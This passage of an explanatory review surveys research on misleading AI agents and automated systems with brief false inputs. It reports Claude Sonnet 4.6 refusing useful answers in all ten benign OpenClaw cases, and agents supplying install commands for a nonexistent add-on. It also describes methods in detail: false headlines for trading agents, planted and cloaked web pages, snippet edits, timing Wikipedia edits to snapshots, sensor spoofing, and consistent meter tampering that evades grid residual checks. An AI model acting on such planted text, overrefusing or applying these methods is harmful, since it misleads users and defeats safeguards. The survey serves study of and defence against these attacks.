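The averages hide differences between the two models. The indicator panel and the invented sources never changed GPT-4o's decision, perhaps because it compared them with the real indicators. It had no similar evidence to check a reported arrest against, and false facts such as this changed its decision in 93% of runs. For GPT-5 the figure was 43%. GPT-5 did not act on the false facts about Apple and Microsoft, where it had planned no trade, but the same reports reversed its decision on the other three stocks in between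 33% and 100% of runs. It may have doubted the reports about Apple and Microsoft, or just declined to sell shares it didn't have. The scoring can't distinguish between these explanations. Unlike GPT-4o, GPT-5 was also misled by the indicator panel, which changed 60% of its decisions.

In nearly all of these tests, the false item came at the end of the news, under a label marking it as adversarial, which an attacker would be unlikely to add. In another test, Wang and Saxena put the item first, as an ordinary, unlabeled headline.

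| Model | Labelled as adversarial | Blended into the feed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, looked immune when a label identified the attack text, but false news changed almost half of its decisions when the label was removed. The item's position also changed, so the label may not explain the whole difference. The sample was three stocks and the twelve texts that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so these figures are a poor guide to the effect of an average false headline. They are still a good reason to distrust any safety test that tells the model which text is the attack. The comparison of 62% with 14% is also harder to interpret, because the label may have weakened planted instructions more than false facts, and the blended test included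 only false information.

Wang and Saxena defend the choice of cheap models partly by arguing that a news advantage lasts seconds or minutes, so a slow model would react too late. That is true of some trading, but their reference agent works from daily prices and decides once per trading day, which leaves time to use a slower model or check a second source.

### Three newer models and four old hoaxes

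The earlier of the two papers, which introduces the FARSIGHT framework for rating trading agents, includes a short set of decision tests in which the agent owns something it can sell. This fills the largest gap in the later paper. Wang and Saxena gave three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon Mobil. They varied the price change over the last five minutes from −6% to +6%, and whether the agent had just bought or was already 3% down. Half the cases included one unsourced headline about an SEC investigation into the company's accounts. Each model answered 324 times.

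DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they were shown the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Nearly every sale covered the whole position. Luna never traded without the headline, but the other two sometimes reacted to the price alone. DeepSeek sold in 89% of the cases without the headline where the price had fallen 6% and its position was already losing money. A false price might therefore lead such an agent to trade even without false news.

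Changing the story had little effect. Luna and DeepSeek also sold in most cases after a false profit warning or a false report of the chief executive's resignation. They did the same under a second prompt that imitates designs in which several agents advise a trader.

Wang and Saxena then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets: the Emulex release, the Associated Press post, a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, and a 2022 post from a fake Eli Lilly account. The table gives the share of decisions in which each model sold.

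| False item | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC investigation, no source | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press post, "the President" for Obama's name | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion | under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly post | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna held in 318 of its 324 decisions on the White House and Pentagon reports, and in 307 of those replies it wrote that the item needed confirmation. This is the best behaviour in any of these experiments, but Luna sold everything on a forged press release, which needed confirmation just as much. A press release may look more official than a post, or bad news about the company itself may weigh more than an explosion in Washington, but the tests don't separate these explanations. Luna also had no way to get confirmation, since it could only buy,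 sell or hold.

Testing agents on famous hoaxes can make them look more robust than they are. Given the Associated Press post with Obama's name left in, Gemini sold only 28% of the time, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. When "the President" replaced the name, it sold 96% of the time. Gemini had apparently recognised the event from its training data, which would not help it with a new hoax.

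### Other attacks on trading agents

Three further studies measure returns rather than single decisions, and their results are less uniform. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) replayed one October of trading in a technology-heavy set of about 100 large stocks, starting with $5,000 and ignoring fees. An agent free to choose its own tools earned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with real news and 5.26% when false stories replaced the news on selected stocks. Real news also more than doubled this agent's volatility, so part of its extra return came with extra risk. A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.83% on false news and kept far more of its money in cash. The false stories ran in coordinated phases over the month, so the study tested a campaign rather than a single item.

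In another test, which is closer to a brief distortion, Yan and colleagues had a compromised data tool report an invented crash and, a day later, an invented recovery. The agent bought heavily during the fake crash and sold everything after the fake recovery.

In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) let an attacking program rewrite Bitcoin news every day for 60 days and learn from the trading agent's reactions. It changed the agent's decision on 16 of the 60 days (26.67%). The program could also go beyond false news by altering the agent's instructions to induce biases such as overconfidence. Without that ability, it changed the decision on 14 days. The agent's return fell only slightly, from 23.50% to 22.27%. Three rival attack methods changed fewer decisions and raised the return, in one case to 52.73%.

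*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) describes an attack that needs only one day in a 14-month simulation. It changes headlines in ways that a person can't see. In one version, lookalike letters from another alphabet stopped the system from matching a headline to its company, so the agent missed a true report rather than reading a false one. In the other, hidden text reversed the headline's apparent mood. The first version misled the system's main language model 99% of the time and the second 67%. The average loss was about 3% of the cumulative return, and the worst case cut the annual return by 17.7 percentage points. Because the system stayed profitable, Rizvani and colleagues think its owner would probably not notice the attack.

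### What a changed decision costs

A high attack success rate is therefore a poor guide to losses. Wang and Saxena measured the cost of one forced trade in a two-month replay of six stocks, with $10,000 of the customer's money and $10,000 of borrowed money. One false item led to an order of about $16,000. On average, the customer ended up $30 better off after false good news and $125 better off after false bad news. These gains are luck, since a position of that size in a large stock moves by more than that in an ordinary week. Even when the false good news arrived every day, the average customer gained $1,309 because the market was rising. However, the account's largest fall from its peak grew by 7.9 percentage points.

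For a single investor, selling on a doubtful headline isn't even clearly a mistake. Wang and Saxena give 6.5% as the typical fall in a share price after news of an SEC investigation. Suppose that selling and buying back costs 0.1%, and let p be the probability that the report is true. If the price hasn't reacted yet, selling is better on average whenever

p × 6.5% > (1 − p) × 0.1%

which holds for any p above about 1.5%. A report with a one-in-fifty chance of being true would justify the sale. An agent that sells at once may thus be acting sensibly on what it knows, and a study that counts every such sale as a successful attack will overstate the harm to its owner.

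Once the price has dropped by the full 6.5%, selling no longer avoids a loss if the report is true, and it gives up the rebound if the report is false. The first agent to sell gets a fair price, but later ones sell at prices that earlier sales have pushed down. When Wang and Saxena simulated 400 agents that all read the same false headline, every run ended in a crash.

None of the single-headline tests included a correction. The false Associated Press post drew a denial within minutes, and the Emulex release led to a halt in trading, but nobody disputed the claim in the feeds these agents saw. The success rates therefore apply to an agent that reads the false item before any denial appears and must decide immediately. They don't measure how often an agent would read that early, or what it would do if the denial were the next item in the feed.

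## How do web-searching agents react to planted search results?

In the trading tests, researchers put a false headline straight into the agent's feed. A web-searching agent has to find a false page before being misled by it, and usually sees competing pages in the same search. The attack therefore works only if the agent reads the false page and believes it. How long the page stays up mostly affects whether the agent reads it.

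### From a question to an answer

The agent turns the user's question into one or more search queries. For each query, a search service returns a ranked list of results, often ten, each with a title, an address and a snippet (the line or two of text under the title). The agent may open some of the pages or rely on the snippets alone. What it reads influences its next query. After some rounds, the agent writes an answer, or books, buys or installs something. Deep-research agents, which write long reports with citations, may go through tens to hundreds of rounds, as Luo, Chen and colleagues describe in *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026).

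The easiest place to plant text is often a page that anyone can edit or comment on, because such a page may already rank well in search results. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) ran 176 questions through three open-source research agents. Sites with user-written content, mostly Reddit, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved. The same pages often appeared for different questions, and one agent retrieved a single YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products. Among commercial agents, user-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports but only 0.4% in OpenAI's.

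An attacker can also publish a new page and push it up the rankings by optimizing it for the search engine or paying for an advertisement. Low-quality pages can also rank highly without any attack. In *SAFESEARCH* (2026), Dong, Guo and colleagues found that 380 of 8,933 top-ranked results (4.3%) came from content farms, which mass-produce shallow articles to sell advertising, or from similar sites. They also asked a small model 1,000 health questions with and without web search. Search reversed its yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

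A website that uses cloaking recognises automated visitors and sends them different text from what people see. Researchers at the security firm SPLX built a page for an invented designer that showed people an ordinary portfolio but gave AI tools text calling her a "Notorious Product Saboteur". The tools repeated the accusation, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Great AI Manipulation* (2025). In another SPLX test, an AI tool ranked an invented job applicant first after reading a résumé written for machines, while people ranked her last. Cloaking can make a falsehood last longer because people don't see the false version, even when they open the agent's source to check it, and so can't report it.

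Finally, planted pages may have hardly any true pages to compete with. This can happen in a data void, a search term for which little relevant information exists online. In *Data Void Exploits*, Mannino, Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied the name Nellie Ohr, which was almost unknown online until 2017, when it became part of a conspiracy theory about the investigation into Donald Trump's links with Russia. They used date-limited Google searches to estimate what people would have found at different times. Pages supporting the theory filled the results first, pages debunking it rose later, and the ranking took two years to settle. A breaking news story can create a similar gap for a few hours, when even a careful agent can't find a reliable page because nobody has published one.

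### One false article at the top

Shah and Ozgur (2026) built small artificial internets in *Synthetic Web* to measure the effect of a single false page. GPT-5 generated four worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. The articles were about invented laws, companies and studies, so that no model could answer from memory. Some sites were unreliable by design, but several independent articles supported each true fact.

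Six models answered 587 questions ten times with ordinary search results and ten times with one false article added at the top of the results for the agent's first search. The agents could search and read for up to 100 rounds and were instructed to be sceptical and compare sources.

One question asked for the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited an invented study, and claimed that the lower figure came from an earlier draft of the law. An agent that believed this claim could dismiss every true article for repeating a known mistake.

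| Model | Correct answers, ordinary results | Correct answers, false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost nothing correctly in either condition.

The agents hardly reacted to the conflict between sources. GPT-5 made an average of 6.45 search and reading requests with ordinary results and 6.61 with the false article. The models' stated confidence stayed high while their accuracy fell sharply. In one run on the question about the fine, GPT-4o read only the false article and gave the wrong figure with 90% confidence. In some runs GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

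People using the same search tool answered 98% of a sample of questions correctly with ordinary results and 93% with the false article. The sample was only 50 questions from one world, but their accuracy shows that the evidence needed to answer correctly was available.

Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models rely on whichever result ranks first. But they never moved the article further down the list, so its position may matter less than the explanation it contains for the conflicting figure. The models are also old by now; the newest is GPT-5, from 2025.

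### Does more searching help?

*Poisoning the Well*, a paper from the software company Salesforce, describes experiments with two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on 641 difficult questions. When the researchers inserted a false document into the search results, about 80% of the answers matched the attacker's answer exactly. The rate was similar whether the document appeared in the first search or the fifth. After retrieving the false document, the agents ran fewer searches and reported more confidence, even when they had looked for supporting evidence and found none.

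These agents were easy to mislead. Without an attack, the larger model answered only about 22% of the questions correctly, so there was often no correct answer for the false document to replace.

The SafeSearch experiments by Dong and colleagues are a better test of whether further searching helps. They cover 300 cases, divided equally among misinformation, advertising, bias, harmful advice and prompt injection. In each case, the researchers added one unreliable page to five genuine results, in the agent's first search only. An attack succeeded if the final answer had the harmful effect specified for that case. The researchers tested 17 models in three agent designs.

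The agent's design strongly affected how often the attack succeeded. With GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the attack success rate was 90.5% when the software ran one search and handed over the results, 77.8% when the model could request its own searches, and 57.4% in a deep-research design that broke the question into parts. The safest combination of model and design was Claude Sonnet 4.5 requesting its own searches, at 4.6%.

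In another test, Dong and colleagues varied how many searches GPT-4.1-mini could make. In one condition the model could stop early, and in the other it had to use all its searches.

| Searches allowed | Success rate, model may stop early | Success rate, model must use them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74.6% | 49.9% |
| 6 | 74.0% | 43.7% |
| 9 | 74.3% | 36.7% |

Raising the search limit had no effect when the agent could stop early. Forcing it to make nine searches halved the attack success rate, though more than a third of the attacks still worked. More evidence can help, but a misled agent has little reason to look for it, which fits the nearly constant number of requests in Synthetic Web.

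Warning the agent in its instructions about unreliable websites had little effect. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1-mini only to screen the results, it recognised 44.2% of the unreliable pages, which cut the attack's success rate by about half. The model could spot many unreliable pages that it would otherwise have used in its answers.

The absolute figures are probably higher than they would be for an arbitrary false page, because Dong and colleagues kept only cases in which the attack had already worked on a small model, Qwen3-8B. This selection affects the comparisons between designs less, since every design faced the same cases.

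### Newer models and several pages that agree

The results for more recent models are mixed. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 44 questions seeking recommendations in health, finance, law and consumer technology, and planted false material in six ways. An attack succeeded if the agent recommended the attacker's product or service. The table gives results for six of the models.

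| Model | One page posing as an institution | Three separate pages that agree | Three pages linked by citations | All six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% | 25.8% |
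| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% | 31.4% |

The last column is lower because it includes three attacks that rarely worked on any model. One put the false claim in the snippet but not on the page. The other two put text on the page that people can't see, which is the study's closest equivalent to cloaking. With Gemini 3 Flash, hidden instructions succeeded in 2.3% of cases and hidden false evidence in 18.2%. Wang and Saxena's trading agent was also more vulnerable to false facts than to planted commands.

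Unlike Shah and Ozgur, Chen and colleagues also varied where the false pages appeared in the list. Position made no significant difference for Gemini 3 Flash, but the number of different sources did. The attack succeeded 39% of the time with one false page, 55% with two and 77% with three that agreed. Repeating the same source added nothing. The finding on position counts against a general rule that agents believe the top result, although the test covers only one model and a different kind of question. The effect of additional sources suggests that an attacker who can falsify only one page for a few minutes is less likely to succeed than one who can keep several up at once.

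Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that the planted results looked coordinated, and it answered from the remaining pages. But false news changed nearly half of its decisions in the blended trading test. Declining to recommend an unfamiliar product may be easier than ignoring an alarming report about a share, so resistance in one task is weak evidence of resistance in another.

Chen and colleagues found a similar reversal when a recommendation turned into an action. They asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, after planting three pages praising a nonexistent add-on. GPT-5.4-mini, which had hardly ever endorsed a planted product, supplied the exact installation command in all ten cases. In a related test with several assistants, GPT-5.5 accepted the invented add-on in 16 of 18 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but it also raised false alarms, failing to give a useful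 answer in all ten OpenClaw cases that involved no attack.

Dong and colleagues report that a developer lost about $2,500 after he used code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page. The code exposed his private key.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest models in these experiments, came out in spring 2026. All the attacks were simulated, since planting false pages on the real web could mislead real people. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of search and research agents, and none had tested a commercial product from the planted page to the final answer.

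### Reading the page and believing it

The Cornell Tech study by Zhang and colleagues is the most useful of these experiments for estimating what a short-lived page can do, because the agent saw the false text only if its own searches returned the page. Most of the other experiments guarantee that the agent receives the false page. In their attack, named WARP, Zhang and colleagues chose the user-written page that an agent retrieved most often for each topic and added about 13 words to its snippet, praising an invented company or product. In one example, a sentence about a fictitious restaurant near Austin led the agent to recommend it alongside real ones.

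The agents never mentioned the invented name without having retrieved the altered page, so the overall rate is a simple product:

P(mention) = P(page retrieved) × P(mention, if retrieved)

| Research agent | Page retrieved | Mention, if retrieved | Mention, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The study's abstract gives a range of 38–51% for runs that retrieved the page. The range across all runs is 22–37%. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and easily misled model. A mention in a report also does less harm than a purchase.

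How often agents retrieve a planted page and how often they repeat its claims both vary with the topic. For weight-loss supplements, none of the agents retrieved the target page, because few user-written pages appeared repeatedly in the search results. For cryptocurrency, they retrieved it but mentioned the invented investment in at most 30% of those runs. In a later test with 460 questions about little-studied supplements, one agent retrieved an altered page 21.5% of the time, and in 10% of all runs it recommended a nonexistent compound.

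The Salesforce results fit the same formula. In a second experiment, the researchers placed the false documents among more than 100,000 others and had the agent search for them. The larger model gave the attacker's answer 22.9% of the time, down from about 80%. If it still gave that answer 80% of the time after finding a false document, it must have found one in about 29% of cases (22.9/80).

In both studies the false text stayed in place throughout. For a brief distortion, the formula needs another factor:

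P(misled) = P(false text is up) × P(retrieved, if up) × P(misled, if retrieved)

A short lifetime reduces the first factor, but Synthetic Web and SafeSearch suggest it may have little effect on the last. The false page appeared only in the results of the first search, and many agents still gave the false answer even though they could have searched again moments later and got clean results. However, these tests measured time in searches rather than minutes, and no true page changed or disappeared between searches.

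### How long does a false edit stay up?

Wikipedia keeps every version of every page, so researchers can measure how quickly editors undo a change. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Carlini and colleagues, covers edits to the English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. Most reversals happened within 30 minutes, but about 35% took longer.

Edits lasted longer in *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026), which looked at newcomers whose edits were undone within 48 hours. The median time to reversal was 105 minutes when another editor undid the edit, and one minute when newcomers undid their own, usually to fix small mistakes. The two studies count different edits. Carlini and colleagues also assumed that each reversal undid the edit immediately before it, which understates the time if the bad edit was older.

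Both studies leave out edits that nobody has undone, so their figures describe only the errors that editors notice. Neither study separates deliberate falsehoods from clumsy or unwanted changes. According to *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023), editors repair most vandalism within minutes, but researchers know little about hoaxes. Plausible errors can last far longer. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) found that many citations of retracted research were still uncorrected when data collection ended. Zhang and colleagues mention an editor of the Chinese Wikipedia whose hundreds of fake articles on Russian history went undiscovered for more than a decade. Their paper has no comparable measurements for planted Reddit comments, although the success of their attack depends on how long moderators leave such comments up.

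Suppose a false edit lasts 105 minutes, and users ask STORM questions at random times that day. The edit is up for 7.3% of the day (105/1,440). At STORM's overall rate of 37.1%, about 2.7% of the reports would mention the false claim. If half of the day's questions arrived during those 105 minutes, the figure would rise to 18.6%.

Breaking news can produce such a rush. An earlier study cited in *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* found that traffic to related Wikipedia entries rises before new articles on a subject appear. People are therefore already looking for information while little of it exists, so an attacker who publishes a false page during the rush doesn't need it to stay up for long. The page also has fewer competing pages then, and Dong and colleagues found that an unreliable page succeeded more often when the search returned fewer results.

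### How can a short falsehood outlast its correction?

The calculation assumes that the agent sees the current page. But a search service answers from an index, a stored copy of the web that it refreshes at intervals. An editor may remove a false edit before it reaches the index, or the edit may remain in the index after the page has been corrected.

Suppose the service copies a page once a day, and a false edit stays up for ten minutes at a random time. The chance that the service copies the page during those ten minutes is 10/1,440, or 0.7%. If it does, the false text stays in the index for 24 hours. Most such edits never reach the index, but the few that do last much longer there, so the index shows each edit for an average of ten minutes (0.7% of 24 hours), the same as the page did. An attacker who can predict when the service will copy the page, however, can turn ten minutes of false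 text into a full day of false results.

Opening the live page would reveal the correction, but agents can't always open it. Reddit blocks the simple page requests that STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink make, so by default all three rely on the search snippet. A cache, a temporary copy that software keeps to avoid fetching a page again, can cause the same delay closer to the agent.

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues analysed the case where an attacker can predict when a page will be copied, though they studied training data rather than agents reading the web. Developers often train models on snapshots of Wikipedia, which are complete copies made at certain times. An edit that is live when its page is copied stays in the snapshot even if an editor undoes it soon afterwards. The researchers estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour of the copying, on average. They relied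 on past records and made no malicious edits themselves.

The three research agents in the Cornell Tech study also keep their own store of sources, interim findings and earlier searches, and write the report from it. Once Co-STORM has cited a false claim in one step of its research, the claim stays in this store and can reach the final text. When Zhang and colleagues gave Co-STORM whole Reddit threads instead of snippets, the planted passage made up only 0.6% of the retrieved text, yet 52.5% of the reports that had drawn on an altered thread mentioned the invented name. Each run ended with one report, but an agent that carries its notes from one task to the next could repeat the claim for much longer.

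Planted text can mislead an agent without being recorded in its notes as a fact. In an attack that Luo and colleagues call agenda seeding, the planted page contains no instructions and only introduces an invented criterion for comparing the options. Across 3,520 simulated research runs, this made the attacker's choice the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports, while conventional prompt injection had almost no effect. An agent plans its later searches from what it has already read, so it could keep applying the criterion after the page was gone.

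## How are sensors and system logs deceived for a moment?

Cars, aircraft and power grids read their sensors many times a second and often respond before a person sees the readings. So a false sensor reading can cause harm in less than a second, whereas a planted web page must stay up until a search agent finds it.

### Phantom images in front of cameras

Driver-assistance systems use cameras to find road signs, lane markings and people. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested two commercial systems with phantoms, which are flat pictures of objects on a road surface or a screen. A Tesla Model X braked for a pedestrian that the researchers had projected onto the road. It also stopped in the middle of a road because a stop sign appeared briefly in a digital billboard advertisement. The other system, a Mobileye 630, warned the driver about phantom road signs.

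Accounts differ on how briefly a phantom can appear and still fool a car. According to the researchers' project website, a stop sign shown for 125 milliseconds stopped the Tesla. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by "phantoms"* gives a threshold of about 125 milliseconds for the Mobileye system and about 400 for the Tesla. The longer figure seems more likely for the Tesla, because the stop sign appeared for half a second in one billboard test. At 60 km/h, a car travels about two metres in 125 milliseconds and nearly seven in 400.

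The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which can't have detected a solid object where there was only a picture. Nassi and colleagues suspect it braked anyway because of a "better safe than sorry" policy. This makes sense if the designers worry only about accidents, since hitting a real pedestrian is far worse than braking for a picture. But it also lets an attacker make the car brake by deceiving only the camera.

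The researchers also built a countermeasure, GhostBusters, which needs no second sensor. Four small neural networks examine the object's light, surroundings, surface and depth, and the system combines their results. It detected 99.4% of phantoms in the researchers' tests, with no false alarms. A false alarm would mean dismissing a real pedestrian as a picture, so a car maker would need much more evidence before letting a car ignore objects the system flags as phantoms.

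The Teslas in the study had hardware versions 2.5 and 3, and there appears to be no published repeat of the test on a newer commercial system. Researchers still use the method on experimental platforms. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), a projector put false lane lines on a test track five seconds into the run and kept them there through an eight-second attack window. The paper distinguishes these lines from attacks that make tiny changes to an image to exploit a flaw in the model. A projected lane line looks real to people too, and software that follows it is working normally, much as a trading agent is when it acts on false news.

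### False satellite positions

A GPS receiver calculates its position and the exact time from satellite signals. These signals travel more than 20,000 kilometres and arrive so weak that a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them. Jamming blocks the signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones that cause the receiver to calculate a wrong position or time.

Military forces mostly use these methods against drones and missiles, but they also affect nearby airliners. In *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, Hunt (2026) describes how an aircraft's position on the map may jump by miles, and how the ground-proximity system may warn the pilots to pull up when they are flying at a safe height. The false signal can also affect the clocks and the weather radar, which also use GPS. Pilots can fall back on radar, ground transmitters, or inertial navigation, which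 calculates position from the aircraft's measured movements.

Estimates of how often this happens vary widely:

- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, counted 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. That is about 57 a day.
- A separate working group, also cited by EconoTimes, estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month, or more than 1,300 a day.
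- GPSWise, a private tracking site, put the number of flights affected by interference at about 900 a day in spring 2026, according to Hunt.
- Finland had 421 reports of interference in the first two months of 2026, after 1,704 in all of 2025, according to Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija* (2026). The daily rate was therefore about half as high again.

These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict one another. One event can affect many flights, and many crews may never file a report. ICAO's count is the most official of the four, but it ends in 2024, so it doesn't show whether the problem is growing now.

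A false position can remain in an aircraft's memory after the false signal ends. Mondo reports that experts advise crews to reset all systems after an affected flight to clear the corrupted data. False alarms may also make pilots less likely to react to real ones. Ron Hay, president of the international federation of airline pilots' associations, told Hunt he feared that his colleagues would lose trust in critical warnings, and another pilot said that crews sometimes have to silence the terrain alarm.

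Part of the official response is to find out where and when interference occurs. In March 2026 the European Union's aviation safety agency and EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, published a joint action plan with shared monitoring and common procedures for crews and controllers. The safety agency's director said that measures such as raising pilots' awareness had contained the risk so far but were no longer enough, according to MD80.it's *EASA ed EUROCONTROL pubblicano un joint Action Plan per garantire operazioni sicure* (2026). Boeing records the symptoms of interference on its aircraft and where they occurred, according to *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* by Thomas, Murphy and colleagues (2026).

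### False echoes in lidar

Lidar measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their echoes. If c is the speed of light and t the time until the echo arrives, the distance is

d = c · t / 2

A lidar sensor measures distance by timing the echoes of its laser pulses, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds indicates an object 30 metres away. The sensor can't easily distinguish an echo from a pulse that an attacker's laser sends at the right moment. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) points out that the attacker never touches the sensor or interferes with its data.

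A false object in front of a car can make it brake hard, which may injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision, according to *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (2022). A false object can also keep the car stopped at a green light. Other attacks hide a real object, so the car drives into it.

The attacker's aim determines how long the deception must last. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reviews the chain from each false signal to its effect on the car. An attacker who hides an object to cause a collision has to keep up the deception almost continuously while the car approaches. A more intermittent attack can make the car's estimate of its own position drift. A false obstacle probably needs the least time, because the car can't undo a hard stop when the obstacle disappears.

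A moving car is harder to deceive. According to *Navigating Threats* (2024), the false signal has to keep pace with the car, or the fake object will seem to jump around. Attacks on real vehicles are still possible. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), researchers attacked software that works out a vehicle's position by comparing lidar scans with a map. In experiments with ground vehicles, they caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane, in all three algorithms they tested.

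An attacker may be able to deceive a lidar with mirrors instead of a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used ordinary flat mirrors to redirect the lidar's own pulses, which made objects appear or disappear. In simulation, this caused Autoware, an open-source driving system, to make dangerous manoeuvres. Like the thermometer in Paris, the sensor took a real measurement, in this case of its own reflected light.

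### Robots steered by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "place the bread slice into the basket", and produces a robot's movements. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), researchers gave this task to a real robot arm. When they held a printed pattern in front of the camera, the arm moved into a position they had chosen in advance and stayed there. It resumed the task when they removed the pattern and stopped again when they put it back.

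The effect therefore lasted only while the pattern was in view, which is the best one can hope for with a brief distortion. A stalled arm can still deliver its slice of bread a minute late, but the same interruption would matter more if the arm were pouring hot liquid.

The researchers also tested patterns on OpenVLA, a widely studied open model, using a standard set of robot tasks. With full access to the model, they made it fail every time. Without that access, the model failed 79.3% of the time with physical patterns. But it also failed 23.5% of the time with no pattern and 39.5% with a harmless one, so the design of the pattern accounted for only about 40 percentage points of the 79.3%.

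*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports a similar drop on another real robot arm, also running OpenVLA. A printed pattern 18 centimetres square reduced the success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. The pattern stayed in the workspace throughout, so these figures don't show how short an exposure would be enough.

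OpenVLA may be a poor guide to other models, because it resisted the attack less well than any other model tested in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). The researchers then retrained OpenVLA's image-processing component on attacked images, which made the model more resistant to both their own patterns and older ones. All these experiments used robots, so they don't show how a car steered by such a model would behave.

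### Can a model of the system expose a false reading?

The control centre of a power grid has more meters than unknown quantities, so it can check whether the readings fit together. Engineers call the unknown quantities the state and write them as a vector x. The meter readings form a longer vector z. A matrix H, which depends on the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines, describes which readings each state should produce:

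z = Hx + e

Here e stands for the small errors of the meters. A computer looks for the estimate x̂ whose predicted readings, Hx̂, are closest to the actual ones. The difference that remains is the residual:

r = z − Hx̂

The control centre assumes that at least one reading is bad if the size of r (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches smaller errors but causes more false alarms, so engineers can set it based on the false alarm rate they accept.

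For example, suppose two power lines supply a factory. The state is the power on each line, x₁ and x₂. Meter 1 measures the first line, meter 2 the second, and meter 3 the total, so the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The meters are equally accurate, and the alarm threshold is 1. The true values are 10 and 20 megawatts, but meter 3 has a small error and reads 30.3.

| Case | Readings z | Estimate x̂ | Residual r | Size of r |
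|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | (10, 20, 30.3) | (10.1, 20.1) | (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.17 |
| Attacker adds 6 to meter 1 | (16, 20, 30.3) | (14.1, 18.1) | (1.9, 1.9, −1.9) | 3.29 |
| Attacker adds 6 to meters 1 and 3 | (16, 20, 36.3) | (16.1, 20.1) | (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.17 |

Changing one meter sets off the alarm, but the residual doesn't show which meter is wrong, because all three entries are equally large. Changing two meters in a mutually consistent way leaves the residual unchanged, so the control centre has no sign that its estimate for the first line is now six megawatts too high.

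In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009), Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that this works in general. Let c be the error that the attacker wants to cause in the estimate, and let the attacker add a = Hc to the readings. In the example, c is (6, 0) and a is (6, 0, 6). The best estimate then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

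The false readings match those the grid would have produced if its state had really changed by c. They pass the test because it checks whether the readings are consistent with some possible state of the grid.

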